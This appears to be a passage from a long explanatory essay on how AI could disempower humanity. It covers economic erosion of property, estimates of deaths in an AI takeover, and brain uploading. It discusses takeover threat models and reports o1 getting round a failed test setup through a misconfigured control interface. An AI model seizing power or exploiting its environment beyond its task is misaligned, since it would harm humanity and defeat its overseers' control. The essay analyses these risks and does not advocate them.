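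An annual tax of 2 percent on wealth would take $15,000 from the family, half of what its shares pay. A government might introduce the tax for reasons unrelated to the family, such as keeping up with a rival's automated army. The government could also leave the state dividend at $30,000 while prices rose.

Rising prices alone could ruin the family. Suppose that over ten years their income doubles to $120,000, while AI companies bid up land and energy until the same food, rent and heating cost eight times as much, or $192,000. The family could then afford more films, software and medical advice than any family today, but not enough food, rent and heating. Like the neighbour with the small field in the earlier example, they would be safer owning land than shares in a company that had to buy its energy.

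Their shares might also be in the wrong companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital does not preserve power when the economy grows quickly. The English landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began, but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats kept their estates, so the example is better evidence that owners could lose influence than that they would go hungry.

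The family might also give its property away. Kulveit's *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026) compares people dealing with far more capable AI systems to a five-year-old dealing with adults. Parents can change what a child wants by persuading, explaining consequences, or offering new experiences. A commenter on the essay expects fraud to become much easier and cites a simulated business contest in which an AI model gave scammers' contact details to a competitor that had asked it to recommend good suppliers. Courts can reverse a fraudulent sale, but it is harder to say what was wrong with a sale that the family wanted to make because an AI companion had talked them into it.

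Legislators could change the law that makes the family owners. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, notes that in practice the state decides who counts as a legal person. Legal systems once treated slaves, women and indigenous peoples as property or dependants. Chesterman argues against giving AI systems legal personality today, but thinks the question may eventually become whether they will recognise us.

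Even if the law stays the same, somebody has to enforce it. Kulveit points out that owning something often means having a row in a database run by a company or the state. If somebody deleted the family's row, the family would need a court to restore it and police to enforce the court's order. When machines do both jobs, the family depends on whoever controls the machines.

### Why property might last

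Property rights already protect many people who produce nothing. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) points out that essentially every developed country makes large payments to elderly, disabled and destitute people, and that these payments need not stop. If one rich citizen cheats on his taxes, the others pay for a legal system that forces him to pay, and each of them keeps paying because the rest would punish them too. This arrangement can last even if the recipients have no power.

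The comparison with pensioners is imperfect. Most pensioners used to work, most workers expect to grow old, and both groups vote. The owners of an automated economy might never expect to need a state dividend themselves. Trammell and Ho accept that people may want a firmer guarantee, and they rank the proposals by how much control each would give citizens over the machines:

- A basic income leaves citizens with only their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate companies.
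- A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder, so it can vote on company policy and still collect dividends if a company moves abroad.
- Giving citizens their own shares removes the state as an intermediary.
- In an extreme version, each citizen would also hold a switch that could shut down or destroy some piece of equipment, so that people could stop machines working much as strikers stop work.

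Trammell and Ho warn that badly designed switches would create immense risks. A switch would help the family in the example if the courts failed, because it works without the courts. It would do little against persuasion, since anyone who could persuade the family to give up their shares could probably persuade them to give up the switch.

Another defence, which Guive Assadi proposes in *The case for AI property rights*, is to let AIs own property, so that they would have something to lose if property law broke down. He argues that the other 49 American states could amend the constitution to seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion, and would easily win a war over it. He thinks they don't mainly because every other owner would then wonder who was next, and people would stop investing. He gives Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921 as an example of the economic collapse that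 follows when a government abolishes secure property. AIs that robbed humans would have similar reasons to distrust one another.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting ours. People who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that he steals from his neighbours. AIs might also secure agreements by inspecting one another's minds for honesty or by jointly building another AI to represent them, and people would not be skilled enough to join such agreements safely. The page gives the example of a city whose laws grant mice most of the property and all the big decisions. We can be fairly sure that the humans living there would take over, though we can't predict when.

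Assadi and his critics disagree mainly about whom AIs would count as owners. He expects AIs to enter the economy gradually, in organisations that mix people and machines, so there is never an obvious moment to exclude humans. He concedes that his argument fails if one AI outgrows all the others, and he worries about AIs that can coordinate far better than people. But he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion driven by software improvements alone at 5 to 10 percent. Someone who expects a rapid intelligence explosion should therefore find his argument much less reassuring than he does.

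Assadi's historical examples are also mixed. Under British rule, some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948. In Tasmania, settlers killed much of the native population and sent the survivors to a penal colony, where they gradually died out. The United States expelled the Cherokee even though they had treaties with it and had taken up the farming methods it recommended. Assadi argues that this was a mistake that hurt the United States, because other tribes stopped trusting its offers. The Cherokee still lost their land, so people would need protection from AIs whether or not the AIs judged their own interests correctly.

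Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use game theory to reach a similar proposal. They argue that today's law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma: each side does best by destroying or permanently disempowering the other, whatever the other does, although the conflict leaves both much worse off. Rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages would allow many small trades that benefit both sides. These trades require people to have something worth buying. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether capable AIs would soon own everything. One of the two replied that much depends on whether humans keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing some goods. But a comparative advantage does not guarantee a living, as Barnett's argument about wages shows. Assadi's proposal avoids this difficulty because it doesn't need anyone to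 want human labour.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses corporations that AI systems would run for human owners. One objection is that these corporations would speed up disempowerment. The paper replies that the profits of automation have to go somewhere, and that an owner has little reason to let an AI spend the company's money on the AI's own aims. This could keep wealth with humans, though possibly with very few of them.

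Obedient AI might also protect its owners' property directly. A commenter on *On owning galaxies* thinks AI may well follow its developer's specification as intended, which would probably leave existing ownership alone. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers whether kind superintelligences might instead even out wealth. It is not optimistic about this, because companies would have to tell their AIs to use their own moral judgement.

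Obedient AI would give the imagined family only limited protection. Their landlord's AI is also obedient, and it raises the rent as far as the market allows, while the energy company's AI lobbies for lower taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can gradually stop serving human interests even if every AI system follows its instructions. They suggest developing AI delegates that would represent ordinary people faithfully. A delegate could explain a contract or warn the family about a bill in parliament, but it would have little bargaining power because nobody would need the family's cooperation.

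### Whether people would resist in time

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to scenarios in which society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The feedback that Kulveit and colleagues describe always makes matters worse, whereas people have also resisted and redirected new technologies. People also act on their expectations. If depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. In the same way, fear of AI could cause a political upheaval before AI could replace most workers. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

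This weakens any claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, though they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. They expect rules that limit AI's role to work mainly as stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and countries that give up the profit may fall behind those that don't. Strikes and protests are also most effective while governments and employers still need people, so resistance is more likely to work if people see the danger early.

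Workers may not see that they are losing their leverage until late. In the formal model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms that combine human and AI workers can reduce the human share smoothly as AI improves. But if the economy has already split into all-human and all-machine firms, a small improvement in AI can make machine production cheaper and drive out every all-human firm at once. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise and then collapse before machines have taken over every task. Workers would then have little to protest about until shortly before their strikes stopped mattering. Neither model gives a probability for its outcome.

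Current evidence is indirect. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in how people actually use language models. It suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If these teams outperform people working alone, but their work reflects human values less and less, important work could drift away from those values even if a person still nominally does it. The paper distinguishes this from gradual disempowerment, which is more permanent and structural, so a pattern among individual users would not show that whole institutions had changed.

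Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the institutions themselves. They would track AI's share of national output separately from labour and capital, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how much popular media humans still make. They would also track how complex legislation is, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it.

### Comfort without control, and death

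Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have a shrinking influence over the economy, culture and government. The paper compares this with many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but marginal within modern states. The imagined family would be in this position if the state kept paying it but ignored its views. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, as the family would if food cost more than its whole income.

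The paper makes a good case that relative disempowerment could happen. It explains why institutions have needed people and how AI could remove that need, and rentier states show part of the effect. For mass death to follow, AI companies would also have to outbid people for land and energy, or suppliers would have to stop maintaining the farms, water systems and supply chains that keep people alive. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, which ends with people unable to afford to survive. But in the earlier example of a tax on land rents, 1 percent of output paid for the land needed to feed everyone. People would die out only if every government, owner and AI system able to pay that much refused or failed to do so.

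Kulveit and colleagues say only that extinction is plausible. They quote a much stronger view from Andrew Critch, who gives a 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction. He expects the last people to die between 2040 and 2050 in most of those cases. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, also doubts that humans would survive such a process for long and knows of no good solution. These personal judgements may be right, but the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe does not establish them.

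The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that humanity will likely end up comfortable but powerless if AI development continues as it is now. It assumes that AIs will care about humanity at least slightly, perhaps because they learned from human writing. People would probably not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources, and AIs might feel the same about us. A mature superintelligence would have no reason to exploit humans as farmers exploit animals, because it would have no use for them. But humanity would receive only a tiny share of the roughly 4 billion galaxies within reach, which would permanently limit what its members could become.

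This default depends on AIs having a small amount of goodwill toward people. One commenter replied that the balance is very fragile, because people would go extinct if AIs valued them a little less relative to other uses of the same resources, and would have a real share of power if AIs valued them a little more. Another pointed out that a superintelligence in a hurry might convert the biosphere into computers before making other arrangements for people.

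A reply defending the essay accepted that AIs might let everyone die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. It counted this as preserving "the future of humanity", which the essay defines so broadly that it need not include any biological humans.

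## An AI takeover: what it would cost to leave humans alive

An AI takeover would give people much less time to object than a decline in their income over decades. AI systems acting against their developers' intentions would seize effectively all power, and human survival would then depend on those systems' goals and on how much they would have to give up to leave people alive. Writers on both sides estimate that this would be a minute fraction of what the AIs could eventually own, but they disagree about whether the AIs would give it up.

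### Why indifference could kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone without hating anyone. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs don't care about us at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." The central claims of *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the book's online supplement, are that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that AI is unlikely to care about us even a small amount.

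In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI could burn plants and animals for energy to think faster or launch space probes sooner. He recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as that area receives from sunlight in a day. Far more energy is available elsewhere, but an AI with no interest in living things would burn the biosphere too, as long as doing so yielded more energy than it took. It would also want the Sun's energy. If it surrounded the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that catches a star's light, the Earth would freeze.

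People might also interfere with an AI's plans. Having built one superintelligence, they could build another, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier for an AI than watching them forever. A participant in the discussion of his essay replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, using modest resources even compared with feeding that person.

Soares isn't reassured about humans' chances by the fact that people keep cows. We keep them because we can't yet turn the same matter into anything more useful, and horse numbers fell sharply once cars arrived. The remaining horses are alive because some people enjoy having them. Soares accepts that an AI that enjoyed having humans around would likewise spare them, but he doubts that anyone knows how to build such an AI.

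### How industry could overheat the Earth

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who answered Soares in that discussion, thinks an AI is more likely to ruin the climate through rapid industrial growth than to block out the Sun. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, relate this waste heat to the temperature of a planet:

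(1 + Δ*T* / *T*₀)⁴ = 1 + 4*Q* / ((1 − *A*)*S*)

Δ*T* is the warming and *T*₀ is the temperature without waste heat, about 288 kelvin for the Earth. *Q* is the waste heat per square metre of surface. *S* is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and *A* is the share of it that the planet reflects, about 0.3. Humanity used 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, which makes *Q* about 0.04 watts per square metre. Solving the formula for *Q* shows how much industry would have to grow to reach the three danger levels that Balbi and Lingam discuss.

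| Warming | Likely effect | Waste heat per square metre | Multiple of human energy use in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Ecosystems may collapse worldwide | 20 watts | 500 |
| 12 °C | Large areas become too hot for humans | 42 watts | 1,000 |
| 42 °C | The planet may lose much of its water | 172 watts | 4,300 |

At 2 percent growth a year, roughly the average since 1800, a thousandfold increase would take about 350 years. If robots doubled the size of their industry every year, it would take ten years, and if they doubled it every month, ten months. The temperature would lag behind, because the oceans warm slowly and the formula describes a planet that has finished warming.

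An AI that wanted to spare people could move its factories into space, or build sealed shelters before the heat became deadly. Either would slow its growth for a while.

### What sparing people would cost

Sunlight is the easiest to calculate of the resources an AI would give up by leaving humans alive. The Earth has a radius of 6.4 million metres and is 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it catches about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. That is about 8,500 times as much energy as humanity uses. Eight billion human bodies, at 100 watts each, run on 800 billion watts, or about a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Growing their food takes far more, because crops store only a small part of the light. Burning the whole biosphere would give an AI only as much energy as the Sun gives off in less than half a millisecond, if Soares remembers his figure correctly.

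But the AI might want the Sun's matter as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains most of the mass within four light-years of the Earth, and that computers need mass and energy. An AI that meant to take the Sun apart would have to change its plans or light the Earth some other way, so keeping humans alive may take more than leaving a gap in a shell of collectors.

For an AI that plans to settle other galaxies, the main cost is probably lost time. Because space is expanding ever faster, distant galaxies are constantly moving out of reach. According to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), something that left today at the speed of light could reach places now up to 16.6 billion light-years away. Each delay shortens that distance by as far as light would have travelled in the meantime. A month's delay therefore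 takes a twelfth of a light-year off the radius. Since volume grows with the cube of the radius, the share of the volume lost is three times as large as the share of the radius:

3 × (1/12) ÷ 16,600,000,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹

An AI that waited a month would lose about 1.5 parts in a hundred billion of everything within reach, and one that waited a year would lose about 1.8 parts in ten billion. An AI willing to give up only a trillionth could wait about two days.

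*A Map of the Universe* estimates that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars. A month's delay would forfeit about 30 billion of them, whereas leaving the Sun to humanity forever would forfeit one.

An AI would give up little by sparing people, but only if it could wait for resources from beyond the Earth. Just after a takeover, the AIs would have little besides the Earth to work with, and people would be farming about a third of its land and using most of what its mines and factories produced.

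### Why a tiny cost is not a reason to pay it

Some people who want faster AI development claim that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky replied in 2024 with an analogy in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, and the same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune of about $170 billion is $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he is unlikely to do it unless he wants to.

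Yudkowsky also doesn't expect people to be able to buy their sunlight. An AI could probably get more from the light by using it than by selling it, as with land in Barnett's argument about wages.

Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI would want all the sunlight when a few gigawatts might do. Part of his answer is that if an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would count it as a failure and build another. He also thinks that training AI on hard problems makes it persistent. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to break into a program and retrieve secret text, but the program had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control interface, started a new copy of the program and had it print the text. Yudkowsky also argues that a mind with many desires would take all the light if even one of them could always use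 a little more energy.

In the o1 episode, the model went to unusual lengths to finish its task, which is good evidence of persistence. But nothing in the published account suggests that it sought anything further once it had the text, so the episode is weak evidence that it would keep seeking more without limit.

Yudkowsky successfully refutes the claim that the size of the solar system gives an AI a reason to spare anyone. But he agrees that an AI that did want people alive could keep them alive with very little of its resources. The remaining dispute is about how likely an AI is to want this, even weakly.

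### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to put numbers on this in 2025 in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He considers three ways an AI could keep people alive:

- Leaving the Earth in a livable state would probably cost less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Greenblatt thinks it would delay them by less than three years and probably by less than one.
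- Moving people into shelters while industry ruined the planet would cost less. He expects a delay of under a month, and is fairly sure it would be under a year.
- Scanning people's brains and keeping them only as uploads might cost about a trillionth.

By the sum above, even a three-year delay costs only about half a billionth, so his figures are consistent with the physics.

Greenblatt then estimates about a 25 percent chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity. He gives an 85 percent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and an 80 percent chance that a small motive is enough. Multiplying these gives about a 70 percent chance that people survive for this reason. He raises this to about 75 percent because he sees a 30 percent chance that the AIs would give up more than a thousandth of their resources to keep humans alive, and because some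 AIs may not want rapid growth at all.

People might die for other reasons too. The AIs might want them dead, or want to change them so drastically that it amounts to killing them. Training could produce such a wish, because humans feature so heavily in it. The AIs might also kill people to win, especially if they were only slightly stronger than their opponents, though they might find human allies useful for a time.

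| Cause | Chance that very many people die | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically changed | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No figure, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figures for the takeover itself apply only if industrial growth has not already killed everyone. The chances of extinction add up to 24 percent, which Greenblatt rounds to 25. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die on average. The expected share of people killed is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

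### Where a slight concern might come from

An AI that learned from human writing might care a little about people even if nobody planned it. Christiano thinks nobody can be confident that a mind with such a messy origin would care nothing for the civilisation that made it. He estimates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend much more than that on aims they hardly think about, such as treating fictional characters well.

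Another participant in the discussion of Soares's essay suggested that AIs might learn a general respect for the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would leave existing humans alone, though it would not want to create new ones.

Soares answers that making an AI care even slightly, and keep caring as it becomes far more capable, is almost as hard as making it fully share human values. Greenblatt thinks a slight concern could easily arise by default, and notes that people have it. But humans are a single example, and unlike AI systems, they evolved among neighbours whose help they needed, so they are only modest evidence about AI.

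The AI might also keep people alive as part of a trade with someone else. It might one day meet aliens who wanted humans to exist and had something to offer. Greenblatt puts somewhat more weight on trade than on kindness.

In acausal trade, agents who can never communicate each do something the other would want, because each works out that the other is reasoning in a similar way. Christiano gives the example of a civilisation that has kept control of its AI. It could simulate other AIs that falsely believe they have just defeated their makers, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that really had won could not be sure it wasn't in such a simulation.

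Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI sees a 1 in 100,000 chance that it is in a simulation whose owners would reward it for sparing the Earth with a thousandth of everything it hopes to gain. The expected reward is then a hundred-millionth of that total, ten times the billionth it might give up by sparing the Earth.

Soares doubts that anyone would pay for this. The simulators could spend their resources on many other things, and he asks why they would choose humans over giant gold obelisks. The invented sum could be applied equally to any other behaviour that simulators might reward. It favours humans only if more simulators would pay for kindness to them than for something incompatible with it. Soares thinks aliens might plausibly buy stored records of human minds, but in that case the AI would already have killed the people.

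### When a slight concern would not be enough

An AI might be impatient. If it valued each year 1 percent less than the year before, it would lose about 1/1,200 of the future's value to it by waiting a month, over 50 million times the share of physical resources it would lose. Greenblatt lists impatience as one of the main reasons an AI's slight concern for humans might not save them, though he adds that an impatient AI would gain less from a takeover and have more reason to make a deal with people first.

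Competition could have the same effect. A delay of a few days hardly changes the total that the AIs end up with, but it may decide which of them gets it. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares expects a single AI to pull ahead too quickly for a long struggle. If there were several, they might make peace and leave people out of the agreement. A participant in the discussion compared them to the colonial powers, which often fought each other while they conquered everyone else.

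An AI might also neglect to keep humans alive. People and organisations almost never handle their very smallest priorities well, even those that need few resources, because each takes some attention. Greenblatt thinks such neglect is possible but unlikely for AIs already organising industry on a vast scale.

An AI might instead care about something close to people but not quite people. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page from the book's supplement, Soares tells a parable about an AI that burns every human for fuel and then fills the galaxies with vaguely human-shaped puppets. The puppets satisfy drives the AI picked up in training, and nobody is there to watch them. Soares thinks an AI may well care slightly about something like humans, but he doesn't count an improved copy of humanity as humanity's survival.

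Another objection is that an AI that cares slightly about humans might not give up a slight share of its resources for them. One reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that loses 1 point for every human it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it can use. The reader thought this AI would slow its expansion to avoid killing eight billion people, which would lose it 8 billion points. But it would lose 30 billion stars, or 30 trillion points, by delaying for a month, so it would wait no longer than about twelve minutes.

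Greenblatt replied to a similar objection that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI would give up perhaps a billionth of whatever it has. Most people have some of this attitude and would not kill everyone on a planet to gain another galaxy, even one they wanted very much. The objector agreed that humans often behave this way but thought it a poor description of AI systems that learn by pursuing rewards. Physical calculations cannot settle the disagreement, because the stars lost to a month's delay are a tiny fraction of the total but still a huge number.

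### Other forecasts

Christiano gives about a 50 percent chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. Greenblatt's 50 percent is instead the average share of people killed, so it includes futures in which a tenth of humanity dies.

Levin, who thinks highly of Greenblatt's work in general, disagrees with him here and expects either few deaths or nearly total ones. He gives these chances for the future as a whole:

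- 63 percent that superintelligence kills less than 1 percent of people;
- 8 percent that it kills between 1 and 99 percent;
- 29 percent that it kills everyone, or leaves a tiny fraction alive in zoo-like conditions.

He adds that about 89 percent of people would die on average in a takeover. His figures give that result if all takeovers fall within the last two groups and the middle group loses half its people, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is 89 percent. Most of the futures with few deaths therefore seem to be ones without a takeover.

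Levin argues that people would fight back if they saw the oceans about to boil, and would either win early or give the AI a reason to exterminate them. He also expects defences to fail suddenly, as hospitals do in a pandemic once they run out of capacity. He compares this with fatal plane crashes, about half of which kill everyone on board, while only a few kill around half the people.

The comparison with plane crashes is weak, because passengers all suffer the same impact, whereas humans live on every continent. The argument about fighting back is stronger, but it matters less if the AI has complete control before the climate changes. Levin's best point may be that today's AI systems usually defy people when they slip into a deluded or malicious persona. An AI in that state might not weigh galaxies against human lives at all.

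All of these numbers are judgements rather than measurements. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. In the earlier discussion of Soares's essay, he put the chance that a takeover kills everyone at about 1 in 3. He later lowered his estimate to a 20 percent chance that it kills more than 99 percent of people, and he now gives 25 percent for extinction.

Greenblatt's result also depends heavily on the chance that an AI has even a slight motive to spare people, which he put at 85 percent. The reader who imagined the points system put it at no more than 10 to 15 percent, most of it from possible trade with aliens. Using that estimate lowers the chance that slight motives save people from about 70 percent to between 8 and 12 percent. Greenblatt and Levin agree that such differences should not much affect what people do now, since a takeover would be a disaster on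 either estimate.

### Who counts as dead

Greenblatt's results also depend on how he counts deaths. In his notes, people who agree to become uploads don't count as dead, but people whom an AI uploads by force do, unless they would accept it after thinking it over. He also counts people as dead if an AI rewires their brains without informed consent and turns them into someone extremely different. He defines extinction as every human dying within 300 years because of the takeover, not counting people who make an informed choice to stop existing.

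If everyone on Earth accepted an offer to become an upload, Greenblatt would count no deaths and no extinction, but humanity would be extinct by Sienicki and Sienicki's biological definition. Greenblatt's 75 percent chance of avoiding extinction therefore includes outcomes in which no biological humans survive, although he expects some people to be alive in the ordinary sense in most takeovers. His rules leave each person to judge whether an upload is the same person as the human it came from.

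Consent is hard to assess when one side holds all the power. An AI could offer people a choice between death, a cramped shelter, and life as an upload with a thousand times the living standard. Most would probably choose uploading. One of Greenblatt's critics called this ambiguous consent at best and thought that many people, by their present beliefs, would consider the result closer to death than to survival. Greenblatt answered that counting such cases as deaths would not change his numbers much, because keeping people physically alive takes only slightly more resources than uploading them. His reply is reasonable for an AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources, but an AI willing to give up only a trillionth might offer only uploading.

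### A small population in captivity

Suppose an AI keeps 10,000 people in a sealed habitat and everyone else dies. Under Greenblatt's rules, this would count as almost eight billion deaths but not as extinction, whereas Levin would group it with extinction.

The species survives if the captives can have children, but only about 1 in 800,000 of the people alive at the takeover survive. Human values might survive in part, depending on what the captives could learn and teach, but humans would no longer be in control. Bostrom would count this as an existential catastrophe if it were permanent.

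An AI with very little concern for people might well keep only a few alive. Feeding eight billion would use almost none of its resources in the long run, but collecting them would take time. To move everyone into shelters within a month, it would have to collect about 3,000 people every second. An AI willing to give up only a trillionth of its future could spend only two days on this, so it would need to collect about 46,000 a second. Collecting a group of 10,000 would hardly delay it.

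The captives might not stay the same either. Soares notes that people who set out to preserve nature might still change it deeply, for instance by ending the suffering of wild animals. An AI with its own idea of what humans should be like could breed its captives to match it, much as people bred wolves into dogs.

Their safety would also depend on one motive lasting indefinitely. If the keeper had a 1 percent chance of losing interest each century, the population would have a 97 percent chance of surviving 300 years, the period Greenblatt's definition of extinction covers, and a 37 percent chance of surviving 10,000 years.

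Conservationists describe a species that lives only in captivity as extinct in the wild. They keep such animals partly in the hope of releasing them, and sometimes they succeed. Przewalski's horse, which for a time survived only in zoos and reserves, lives wild in Mongolia again because its keepers wanted to release it. People who had lost all power to an AI would also depend on it wanting to release them, and it might care about them just enough to keep them alive without wanting that.

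## Uploading: whether a person can survive as software

If an AI uploaded everyone on Earth, they would survive only if an upload can be conscious and is the same person as the human it came from. Engineers could learn to make uploads without settling either question. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set both questions aside in *Whole Brain Emulation*, the best-known plan for the engineering.

### From a brain to a program

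The plan has five steps.

1. Preserve the brain. Technicians treat it with chemicals that hold its fine structure in place. With present methods, its owner is dead by this point.
2. Scan it. Machines cut the brain into very thin slices and photograph each one through a microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, and most experts at the workshop behind the plan thought that each point in the scan should measure about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.
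3. Reconstruct the wiring. Software lines up the pictures, follows each neuron from slice to slice, and finds the synapses, where one neuron passes signals to another.
4. Model the parts. Researchers write equations for how each type of neuron and synapse responds to signals and changes with experience.
5. Run the model. A computer works through the equations moment by moment, while a simulated or robotic body supplies sensations and carries out movements.

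Nobody needs to understand how a brain thinks to emulate it, just as someone can photocopy a letter in a language they can't read, but they do need to know which details to copy. A program that emulates an old games console reproduces the bits in the console's memory and ignores the electrons in its wires. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that brains also have a level below which the details stop mattering. Most of the workshop participants guessed that this level lies somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. If no such level exists, emulation may be impossible in practice.

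Copying the outward behaviour is not enough either. Let *x*(*t*) be the state of a brain at time *t*, *I* its input and *O* its output:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)) and *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A simulation gives nearly the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, by whatever method. An emulation also follows the same rule from one state to the next, although it may represent the states differently. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if a friend mentioned a childhood event that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make up the details. An accurate emulation of the writer would either remember the event or say that it didn't.

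Even a very good emulation would soon do something the original would not have done. Brains are noisy, and a network of only three neurons can behave chaotically, so small differences grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore ask only that the emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done.

### How far the work has come

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The table shows what researchers had achieved by September 2025.

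| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Working models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 300 | About ten complete maps | 136 neurons and a virtual body that crawls towards a chemical |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections under way | Single circuits, such as one that controls the eyes |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
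| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Patches of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Tests of whether computers can handle the size |

The fly is the largest animal with a finished map of its whole brain. The map, published in 2024, contains 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections, according to Ámbito's *¿Es posible transferir la mente humana a una computadora para siempre?* Philip Shiu and his colleagues used it to build a model with one adjustable number, the strength of a synapse. After they set that number using one known feeding response, the model got 91 percent of 164 experimental predictions right. However, the model's neurons stay inactive until stimulated, whereas a living fly's brain is always active.

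*Uploading Yourself to the Cloud*, by Hughes and Eisikovits, describes a simulated fly brain that the company Eon Systems connected to a virtual body, which walks and grooms itself. *Това не е фантастика* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, dates the demonstration to early March and presents it as a transfer of consciousness. The demonstration is no evidence of that, because lifelike movement doesn't even show that a program emulates a brain. Another virtual fly walks and flies under the control of an ordinary artificial neural network, which learned by imitating the recorded movements of real flies.

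Estimates of the time and money needed to map a whole mouse brain have fallen quickly. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that it would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for people to check the traced neurons. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, it could now take about five years and cost $100 million. Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its size, give each neuron its own colour, and leave most of the checking to AI. The estimates are still projections, and the largest projects under way aim to map 2 or 3 percent of a mouse brain.

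The essay's author expects the first human emulation within decades rather than years. A scan of one human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, enough to fill at least two billion one-terabyte disks. Running the model may be easier. If a human neuron needs as much computing as Zanichelli and colleagues allow for a mouse neuron, a whole brain needs about 26 to 340 quadrillion operations a second and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory. The largest supercomputers have that much, though moving signals between their processors fast enough is a separate problem.

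If an intelligence explosion comes first, AI systems might solve these problems much sooner, but whoever controlled those systems would also decide who could use the results.

### What a wiring map leaves out

Researchers finished the first wiring map of the roughly 300 neurons in the worm C. elegans in 1986, but they still have no full emulation of the worm. Many of its neurons also influence one another through chemicals that drift between cells outside synapses. Randi and colleagues stimulated individual neurons in the worm's head and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring suggested.

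Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells well but reveal little of their chemistry. The resulting maps mostly lack the receptors that determine how a neuron reacts to a signal, and they often miss gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. They also don't show how connections grow stronger or weaker with experience, which a model needs in order to learn. An emulation without this ability might remember events from before the scan but be unable to form lasting new memories.

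Recording the living brain would fill some of these gaps, but no method can record nearly all the neurons of any animal at once, and light scatters too much in a mouse's brain to reach the deeper neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues propose studying small animals to learn rules for inferring what a neuron does from its structure and chemistry, then applying those rules to larger brains.

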